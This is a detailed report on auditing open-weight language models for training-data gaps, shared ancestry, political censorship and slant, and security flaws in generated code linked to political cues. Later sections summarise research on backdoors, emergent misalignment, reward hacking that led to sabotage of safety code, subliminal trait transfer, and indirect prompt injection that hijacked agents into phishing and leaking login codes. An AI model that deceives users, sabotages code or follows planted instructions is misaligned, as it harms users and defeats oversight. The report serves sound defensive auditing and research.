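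These experiments covered one scientific field, and the models had no chat training. A political event may be harder to filter out because thousands of documents mention it in passing. Filtering also seems to work less well on general tendencies than on precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which models trained without toxic text did not reliably resist attempts to make them produce it.

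Even clear evidence that a subject is missing from the training data doesn't prove that the developer removed it on purpose, since the original sources may have barely covered it. The auditor can check this by asking the model about events of similar date and prominence. If the model knows about several minor protests in a country but not the largest one, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a website or dataset supplier may have removed the material before the developer collected it.

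A model's knowledge of a subject also doesn't prove that the developer never tried to filter that subject out of the training data, since the filter may have failed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a finding that a filter used for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

### Testing where a model came from

When a developer doesn't name the base model, as happened with Cursor's Composer 2, the weights can reveal it. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes how to test whether two models began from separate random starting points. In simplified form, the test relies on the fact that the units in a layer, each of which computes one number, have no natural order. In two separately trained models, unit 17 of one has no special connection to unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning adjusts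 the units but leaves them in place. The auditor can therefore do the following:

1. Measure how closely each unit in one model resembles the unit in the same position in the other.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and measure again, many times.
3. Count how many shuffles produce a resemblance at least as strong as the original one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a match this close if the models are unrelated. If none of 999 shuffles equals the original resemblance, the p-value is 0.001. The p-value is valid whatever data the two models trained on, and the test still works after extensive fine-tuning. Another version of the test can identify which parts of two models are related, but it doesn't give exact p-values. It detected layers shared by Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B, and showed how Meta cut down Llama 3.1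 8B to make the starting point for Llama 3.2 3B.

A match doesn't show which model came first, and both could descend from a third. The auditor also needs the weights of both models, so the test can't link a download to a closed model.

Weaker comparisons can lead to arguments that nobody can settle. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group had measured how the spread of certain weights changes from layer to layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. The correlation is hard to interpret without data on how often separately trained models of similar design reach the same figure.

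It is even harder to show that a developer trained its model on another model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. A model trained this way can start from its own random weights, so a test of the weights would correctly find the two models independent. The remaining evidence is similar behaviour, such as a model introducing itself as a competitor's assistant or repeating the competitor's unusual mistakes. These similarities suggest distillation, but they can also come from the large amount of chatbot-generated text on the web, and two developers may have bought the same example conversations.

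### From single documents to a whole corpus

An auditor usually cares more about whether the training data covered a subject fairly than about whether it included one article. Membership inference is more promising for groups of texts, because weak signals add up. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 means that the average scores of 100 members and 100 well-matched non-members would differ by about 4.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the effect of a slight mismatch in date or style adds up too, and testing more academic papers would not help where the AUC is 0.50. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that methods of this kind can identify a group of similar samples that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them it trained on. This flaw is serious in a copyright case but matters less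 to an auditor checking coverage of a subject.

Extraction can establish that a particular passage was in the training data. But models memorise some texts far more readily than others, so the number of passages extracted from each of two newspapers is a poor guide to how much of each the developer used. Tokenizers give proportions for whole languages and broad types of source, but don't identify individual documents. The fine-tuning test for withheld knowledge can show that the training data covered a subject, but not which documents covered it.

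Ancestry tests can help an auditor find a model's training data, although they provide no direct information about it. If an unfamiliar model turns out to descend from OLMo, the auditor can search OLMo's published data, and only the later training remains unknown.

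## Tests of released models for censorship and political slant

An auditor can also ask a model about sensitive subjects and judge its answers. Researchers have done this most often with Chinese models, partly because Chinese law makes the sensitive subjects easy to predict. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes rules from 2023 that require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that subverts state power. Unlike with most other kinds of bias, an auditor can start from a list of obvious subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Taiwan and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

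### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. According to Remler, the political test had 190 questions in Mandarin and English, on subjects from Tiananmen Square to China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. CAISI scored each model by the percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers reflected. It ran the downloaded weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the results.

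Remler gives the figures for the two R1 models, and Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives rounded ones for V3.1:

| Model | Released | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |

The American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the American ones, but results varied a lot around that average. In English, the original R1 did no worse than the American models. The score could also miss answers that leave out an embarrassing fact without repeating a talking point.

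In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested with a larger set of questions. When tested in Chinese, the model reflected about 26% of the talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528, but it reflected only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A company that tested this model only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in its September report.

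Just Security stated in August 2026 that CAISI had found this alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model across Mandarin, English, and other languages". Remler wrote both that commentary and *Red Lines*, which bases the claim mainly on the jump from R1 to R1-0528. The jump was real, and China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) also describes R1-0528 as giving stock political slogans where earlier versions had at least attempted a full answer. But the scores for V3.1, released three months later, were less than half of R1-0528's in Chinese and less than a third in English. With 190 questions, the standard error on scores like these is at most about three percentage points, so the fall in Chinese is too large to be due to chance. The results for Spanish and Arabic come from a single round of testing, in which Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly uncensored.

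CAISI's later reports can't settle the matter because they don't include the political test. CAISI (2026) evaluated only DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards against misuse, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about hacking. CAISI's published results show that Chinese models differ widely, but they don't establish a steady trend.

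The broadest results for newer models come from the testing company Vals AI. Its study *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) put hundreds of free-response questions in five languages to Chinese, American and other models, and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). Some Chinese models criticised Beijing outright. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and more often endorsed the official position. An audit that counted only refusals would miss those endorsements.

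The German company Aleph Alpha got a worse result in September 2026. It tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17% to 41% of the answers balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The two results are compatible because a benchmark of the most sensitive topics will produce a worse score than a broader one.

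### How much the language matters

Ozerov also found that Chinese models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English. Most of the American models did too, though the gap was much smaller. Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, drew slightly more favourable answers than the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests that seem to contradict this. Three Chinese chatbots were given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. But an online chatbot service can add its own filters and instructions on top of the model, so the findings are a poor guide to the weights alone.

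*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports the reverse pattern on the status of Taiwan. DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one in English, while Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suggests that the developers deliberately aimed propaganda at foreign readers. Ten questions are too few to support that claim. Even if DeepSeek's four extra failures in English were all on questions it had passed in Chinese, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125, and Kimi's results differ by only one question.

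Political slant can also appear when a model is questioned in the language of a country other than its developer's. CEPA describes an audit by the group Policy Genome, which put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims. An auditor should therefore test a model in the languages the organisation will use and those of the countries it will ask about.

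### Academic audits of refusals and omissions

Pan and Xu (2026) compared models from China with models from elsewhere on politically sensitive questions. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), summarising the study in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, report that the Chinese models refused far more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. Measuring all three is useful because a developer could reduce refusals, the most visible of them, while leaving the answers short or wrong.

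Another way to look for omissions is to compare the working that a reasoning model writes out with its final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. For 12 topics (1.9%), DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank. For another 72 (11.1%), R1's working discussed the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. The researchers also gave R1's working to DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, and compared V3's answer with R1's. R1's answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation.

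The team found neither kind of censorship on its 20 neutral comparison topics. That is weak evidence, because a model that dropped the keywords 11.1% of the time on every subject would still have about a 10% chance of dropping none across 20 topics. The comparison between the model's working and its answer is stronger evidence. However, the team used DeepSeek's online service, and at least the error messages came from that service, so a downloaded copy wouldn't produce them.

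Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the censorship in R1 itself. According to Ko, they found important differences between the online service and a local copy, but also censorship that persisted across languages and carried over into other models trained on R1's outputs; a filter on the service alone could not produce that. Most of R1's refusals in their tests were political and unrelated to safety, according to Casademunt and colleagues. Renting the model from an American company doesn't necessarily remove the political slant either. Remler cites research in which DeepSeek-V3, hosted on Microsoft's cloud, still followed the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

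Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed an experiment to rule out the possibility that high refusal rates only reflect a model's caution about politics in general. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, which made 216 prompts. Only the city names and the word for the government changed, so a request about Beijing and Shanghai became one about Washington and Atlanta, or about the fictional Kingsport and Fairhaven. Half of the requests supported the government and half opposed it. Some asked for help organising other people, while others only expressed an opinion.

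The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They also objected more to organising than to criticism, even when the organisers wanted to support the government. Earlier research on censorship of Chinese social media found that the authorities had the same priority, tolerating a fair amount of complaint but suppressing anything that could bring people onto the streets. General caution wouldn't produce this pattern. The models also refused some plain criticism, although they could tell it apart from organising when the team asked them to classify the requests.

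The same team's comparison between countries was much less reliable because it included only four models from each, so the choice of models can decide the result. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests. But when the researchers reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in every possible way, 24% of the assignments produced a difference at least that large. Leaving out two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, reduced the difference to −0.9 points.

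Censorship training can also affect answers that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the CCP's messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, regardless of which country the question was about. A company with no interest in Chinese politics may therefore still get answers that contain CCP messaging.

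### Drawing out facts that a model denies

Casademunt and colleagues showed that Chinese models often have the facts they deny. They built their test in four steps:

1. An American model, GPT-5.2, wrote 80 questions on each of 12 censored subjects.
2. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered every question five times. The team selected 100 questions with the least accurate answers, used 10 to tune their methods and kept 90 for the test.
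3. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, answered each question 20 times. The team extracted the facts that appeared in at least three answers and had a different model check them, which left more than 1,500.
4. The censored models answered each question ten times, and another model counted how many of the facts they mentioned, left out or contradicted.

Because the team chose questions that Qwen3 answered badly, the results say nothing about how often it misleads ordinary users. But Qwen3 occasionally gave a correct and detailed answer to a question it usually answered falsely, which suggested that the information was there. The researchers then tried to bring it out on purpose:

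| Method | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Puts the question into a document without the usual chat format and lets the model continue the text | Among the most effective |
| Worked examples | Places 16 truthful answers on other subjects before the question | Among the most effective |
| Started answer | Writes the opening words of the model's reply | Fewer refusals and more facts |
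| Honesty fine-tuning | Trains the model on examples of honesty unrelated to China | Best for the smaller model |
| User's turn | Lets the model continue the user's side of the conversation | Worse than asking directly |

Fine-tuning the smaller of the two Qwen3 models produced the largest gain. Across ten answers to each question, the original model revealed 26% of the facts and the fine-tuned one revealed 73%. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the model.

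The text-completion document that worked best described a censored Chinese AI, quoted its evasive answer and then introduced an unbiased AI's reply, which the model had to write. That wording encourages the model to criticize China, whether or not it has any evidence for the criticism. The scoring partly addresses this problem, since a model can't match specific names, dates and symbols just by adopting a critical tone. Worked examples avoid the problem and performed about as well.

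Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty scores rose notably from below 30 out of 100. An auditor needs no special equipment for either method. Replacing the truthful examples with unrelated chat still helped, so the censorship may weaken naturally in a long conversation. An audit of single questions could then give a different result from everyday use. No method eliminated all false answers.

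The team also asked each model to judge its own earlier answers, presented as if another model had written them. Each did this almost as accurately as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A company could use the censored model to screen thousands of answers cheaply, but someone would still have to think of the right questions.

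### Slant in American and European models

American and European models have political leanings too. In a 2023 study covered in Ko's review, Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT two standard political questionnaires and found consistently pro-environmental, left-libertarian answers. In 2026, Peng and colleagues tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East. Most leaned left or centre-left, and a model's size and openness were poor predictors of its position. An organisation therefore can't assume that an open-weight model is more neutral than a closed one.

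Chen and colleagues (2026) had models vote on proposals from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then compared their votes with the official records of how politicians voted. The models tended to vote with the left or the centre, and showed a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties. In a 2025 Stanford study, both Republicans and Democrats also perceived a left-leaning slant when models discussed politics.

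These studies measure opinions, while the audits of Chinese models also measure the denial of documented events, so asking which slant is "bigger" makes no sense. CAISI's test doesn't help with the comparison because it counts only the CCP's talking points. An American model that repeated Washington's position on every question would pass.

Western models also occasionally repeat Chinese official positions. Ozerov found several examples, some in routine tasks where nobody had asked for a political view. OpenAI's latest image model, for instance, sometimes added official Chinese wording that implies Taiwan is part of China. Such wording could easily reach a customer if nobody checks the output.

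### Choosing a neutral baseline

Every score for slant depends on what the auditor counts as neutral. In Ko's test, an answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, so an answer that set out both governments' claims without taking a side would fail. The Chinese government would grade the same answers very differently. Ozerov acknowledges this difficulty and defines a pro-China lean partly by how an answer looks "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

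Other baselines also have problems. Parliamentary votes provide a real political spectrum, but the centre of the Dutch parliament differs from that of the American Congress. Surveys of users depend on who takes part. Comparing a model with other models shows only how it differs from them, and if most models lean left, an average one will too. Even the list of facts in the Casademunt study came from an American model, although a second model from a different American company checked it.

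Separating questions of fact from questions of value helps an auditor. Whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is a matter of evidence, so an auditor can mark a denial as wrong without taking a political position. For a question of value, such as whether a country should raise taxes, the organisation has to decide what it wants from the model, for example a fair account of the main arguments.

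For many questions in between, the auditor can use the kind of swap Liu and colleagues used. If a model helps draft a petition against one party but refuses to draft the same petition against another, the auditor has found unequal treatment without defining the political centre. Swaps work best for requests like this one, where the facts don't affect the right response, whereas truthful accounts of press freedom in Norway and North Korea should differ.

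### Four explanations for a slant

The same slant can come from one-sided source data, filtering, fine-tuning, or distillation from another model. The cause matters because a user who knows how to ask can still get a fact that the model was trained to suppress, but not one that was filtered out of its training data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The base model has the slant, and so do other developers' models in the same language | Compare languages, developers and base models |
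| Filtering | Specific facts are missing however the auditor asks | Try to draw the facts out, then fine-tune on unrelated text |
| Fine-tuning | The base model gives facts that the chat model withholds | Compare the chat model with its base model |
| Copying | The slant resembles that of a particular other model | Train one base model on answers from different models |

There is good evidence that source data contributes to political slant. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Waight and colleagues (2026) found text from state-controlled media in training data and showed that such text can make a model more favourable to the institutions the text promotes. This would explain why American models also give more pro-China answers in Chinese, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap is much larger in Chinese models. It also can't be the only reason that answers vary, because Ozerov changed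 some models' answers by telling them that they were working for a company in the United States or in mainland China, while keeping the language of the question the same.

The facts that Casademunt and colleagues drew out of Qwen3 can't have been filtered out of its training data. A later stage of training, most likely fine-tuning, must have taught the model to withhold them. Other facts may still have been filtered out, and Remler thinks Chinese developers probably use both methods. For facts that no prompt brings out, the tests described earlier would help determine whether the model never learned them or is withholding them.

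Copying is the hardest explanation to establish, but Casademunt and colleagues found an example. Training Qwen3 on a standard set of chat questions and answers made it more truthful about censored subjects, while training it on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made it less truthful. Only the answers differed, so they must have caused the difference. Copying can also be incomplete. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, and the team found that this model stated falsehoods much less often than R1, perhaps because Llama is uncensored.

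These explanations can overlap, and an auditor without the base model may not be able to separate them. Liu and colleagues say that their experiment can't identify which stage of training produced the refusals.

### Whether anyone has found a deliberate backdoor

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used language model. To do so convincingly, researchers would have to identify the trigger, reproduce the behaviour it switches on, and provide evidence that somebody planted the backdoor on purpose.

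Some reports of a "DeepSeek backdoor" concern the company's website rather than the model's weights. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* refers to hidden code with direct links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. According to Remler, the security firm Feroot found that DeepSeek's web login page contained links to the infrastructure of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Both would be good reasons to avoid the website, but a company that downloads only the weights never runs that page. Remler makes a strong case against Chinese models in general, but treats backdoors in them as a future possibility, suggested by past discoveries in Huawei's equipment.

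Tests have found that the weights of some Chinese models produce less secure code when the prompt mentions certain political subjects or clients. Nobody has shown that the developers intended this. The result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder comes from Hirundo, a company that also released a modified version of the model. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no outside replication of that result as of 1 November.

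Political censorship resembles a backdoor in some ways, since it is often deliberate and a particular topic triggers it. But it is easy to find, because anyone who asks a few obvious questions about Tiananmen Square will encounter it, and the researchers in all these audits knew roughly which subjects to try. They would not know what to try for a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, so the lack of a public discovery is only weak evidence that none exists.

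## Effects of training choices on unrelated tasks

The training that shapes a model's answers on political topics such as Tibet may also affect the security of the code it writes, so it can matter even to a company that only wants the model to write software. A test of the model's political answers wouldn't detect this effect. The best-known evidence is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1 by the security company CrowdStrike.

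### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights of the full R1 model, so filters on DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They kept the tasks the same and varied one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

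The team combined 121 versions of the sentence, including the plain one, with 50 tasks to make 6,050 prompts. They sent each prompt five times, or 30,250 requests per model. A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its scoring, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

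In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of the Falun Gong requests, often after planning a full answer in its written reasoning.

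In a follow-up, the team combined several of these subjects in one prompt for a complete web application. R1 built a working site for a Uyghur group, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but did not restrict access to that page or to users' data. When the team repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

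### How well the numbers support the conclusion

CrowdStrike's headline figure, an increase of "up to 50%", is the relative rise from 19% to 27.2%, which is actually 43%. In absolute terms the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra vulnerable answer in twelve. Each version of the prompt had 250 answers, so the comparison is between roughly 68 vulnerable answers and 48. If all the answers were independent, the difference in standard errors would be:

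*z* = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(0.272 × 0.728/250 + 0.19 × 0.81/250) ≈ 2.2

That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. But the 250 answers came from only 50 tasks, and if R1 makes the same mistake every time it attempts a task, five attempts provide little more information than one. Using the same tasks for both prompts reduces the uncertainty about the difference between the two rates, because a difficult task raises both. Calculating the true uncertainty would require the results for each task, and CrowdStrike gives only overall rates.

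The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. CrowdStrike could compare 120 altered prompts with the plain one. Even if none of the alterations had an effect, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one rise as large as the Tibet result would be more than 80%. A standard correction for 120 comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0004, and the p-value for this result is far above that. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but doesn't name the test it used or any correction.

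In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a column on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results. CrowdStrike's study gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the industrial control system, and Uren assumed those rates were less alarming.

CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer this. The total of 121 fits a design that paired each of 12 general descriptions of the customer with each of nine places or groups (counting "none" in both lists) and used 13 named organisations alone. Each place would then have 3,000 answers, so a rise of three percentage points would be about three standard errors, before allowing for repeated tasks. An average for all the Tibet prompts would therefore be far more informative than the figure for one of them.

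The prompt behind the 27.2% figure mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system, and R1 may write worse code for industrial control systems anywhere. A prompt that mentions the industrial control system but no place would be a fairer baseline. CrowdStrike tested one but doesn't report the rate. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how surrounding code affects the security of generated code, warns that security-themed text may change a model's output even when it is irrelevant to the task.

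The judge and the refusals add uncertainty. The judge is wrong about one answer in eleven, which is a high error rate for measuring a difference of 8.2 points. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference, but if the judge scored code mentioning Uyghurs more harshly, it could create a false one, and a check on 85 mixed answers can't rule that out. Refusals leave no code to score, so if R1 refused mostly the easier Falun Gong tasks, the remaining code would look worse even if its quality hadn't changed.

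CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected its code. The effect may not be specific to Chinese politics. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a summary of earlier CrowdStrike results, lists Islamic State alongside Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan. Governments around the world condemn Islamic State, so R1 may do worse work for any customer it associates with condemnation.

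### Tests of other models

Nobody appears to have repeated CrowdStrike's experiment exactly, but two companies have run similar ones. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said the customer was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 had smaller increases, of 20% and 5%. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

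The study included useful controls, such as prompts for a local restaurant and a hobby photographer, but because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. That averages less than one scored run for each combination of the five models, eight tasks and 27 prompt versions, so the smaller changes could easily be noise. Booz Allen is a government contractor that promotes its own testing of AI models and recommends banning Chinese ones, but it acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

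*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by Hirundo, which sells a fix for this problem. Qwen3-Coder built the same web service 190 times for each customer, and Hirundo attacked every working copy with ready-made exploits. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. When the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong, the risk that one user could see other users' private data was 28% higher. Both figures are relative increases, and the 19% is unrelated to R1's 19% baseline.

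This design avoids two weaknesses of CrowdStrike's study. It tests for flaws by attacking the code, which gives better evidence than a model's opinion, and it compares two defence contractors, which keeps the industry the same. But the experiment used only one kind of app, so it is a poor guide to Qwen3-Coder's other work. Asking for secure code didn't remove the gap between the US contractor and neutral customers. The gaps disappeared after Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment. That supports a link between political training and insecure code, though only outside replication could settle whether it is real.

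Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen went as far as Luria, who describes their results as early evidence of backdoors. A statistical tendency to write somewhat worse code for certain customers could be an accident of training, and two lines of research show how such accidents can happen.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike favours the explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow task makes it behave badly in many others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended dangerous acts, and others said that AI should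 enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

The team varied the training examples to find out what caused this:

| Fine-tuning examples | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Misaligned about 20% of the time |
| Secure code | Almost never misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost never misaligned |
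| Insecure code only when a trigger was present | Misaligned almost only when the trigger was present |

The security class examples contained the same kind of insecure code as the first set, so the code alone can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the first set taught the model to act like an assistant that deceives its users, and the model then behaved the same way on other tasks.

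Results vary a lot with the questions, the model and the data. The rate of misaligned answers was about 6% on a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance. Open-weight models were generally less affected than GPT-4o. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and found the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

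A developer can also cause this without choosing harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread to other tasks, much as the security-class context did in the earlier experiment.

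This research shows that a tendency can spread from one task to another, and the trigger experiment shows that it can be confined to certain contexts. CrowdStrike's explanation requires roughly this, but these models were trained to deceive or cheat, whereas political training teaches a model to refuse questions and repeat official positions. It isn't obvious that this would make a model write worse code for a Tibetan power station. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a clean model on official Chinese answers and comparing the code it writes for otherwise identical Tibetan and Norwegian customers.

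### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. Numbers from a teacher with no special liking for owls didn't have this effect.

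Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, almost 10% of the student's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, before training the student.

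The trait generally passed on only when teacher and student started from the same weights or very similar ones. A simplified calculation explains why. Let Δ be the small change to the weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

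step = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

Here *η* is a small positive number that sets the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's original change is *η* times the squared length of *J*Δ, which can't be negative. So copying the teacher's outputs on any subject, even lists of numbers, tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. The argument fails if the two models started from unrelated weights, because the same change to the weights would then have a different effect in each.

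In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that subliminal learning is fragile. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. In the original experiments with an open-weight Qwen model, only some animal preferences passed from teacher to student.

CrowdStrike also found the same biases, often more extreme, in code from the smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's answers. Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain this, because Llama and R1 didn't start from the same weights. Ordinary imitation of what R1 wrote is a more likely cause.

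The risk is greater for an organisation that uses a downloaded model to write training examples for another copy of the same model. The second copy could pick up some of the first one's traits even if staff check every example for political content and find none. An ancestry test can identify the pairs of models where this is most likely.

### Agents that follow instructions in their inputs

Models can also inherit a weakness that the developer failed to train out. An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by reading email or running commands. It receives both its user's instructions and the documents it works on as text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction from the user. Someone who plants such a sentence can hijack the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

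In its September 2025 tests, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek-R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions of this kind. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

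Newer open-weight models can be much harder to hijack. In July 2026, CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried hijacked the model. For each model and situation, CAISI used a separate set of examples to pick the most effective attack, then measured how often that attack worked.

Testing a model only against a fixed list of known attacks understates the danger because a real attacker can adapt, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept searching for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. CAISI also left the closed models' additional safeguards on and added none to the open-weight models, since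 self-hosters normally run open-weight models without them. That is a fair comparison for a buyer, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the closed and open-weight models comes from the weights.

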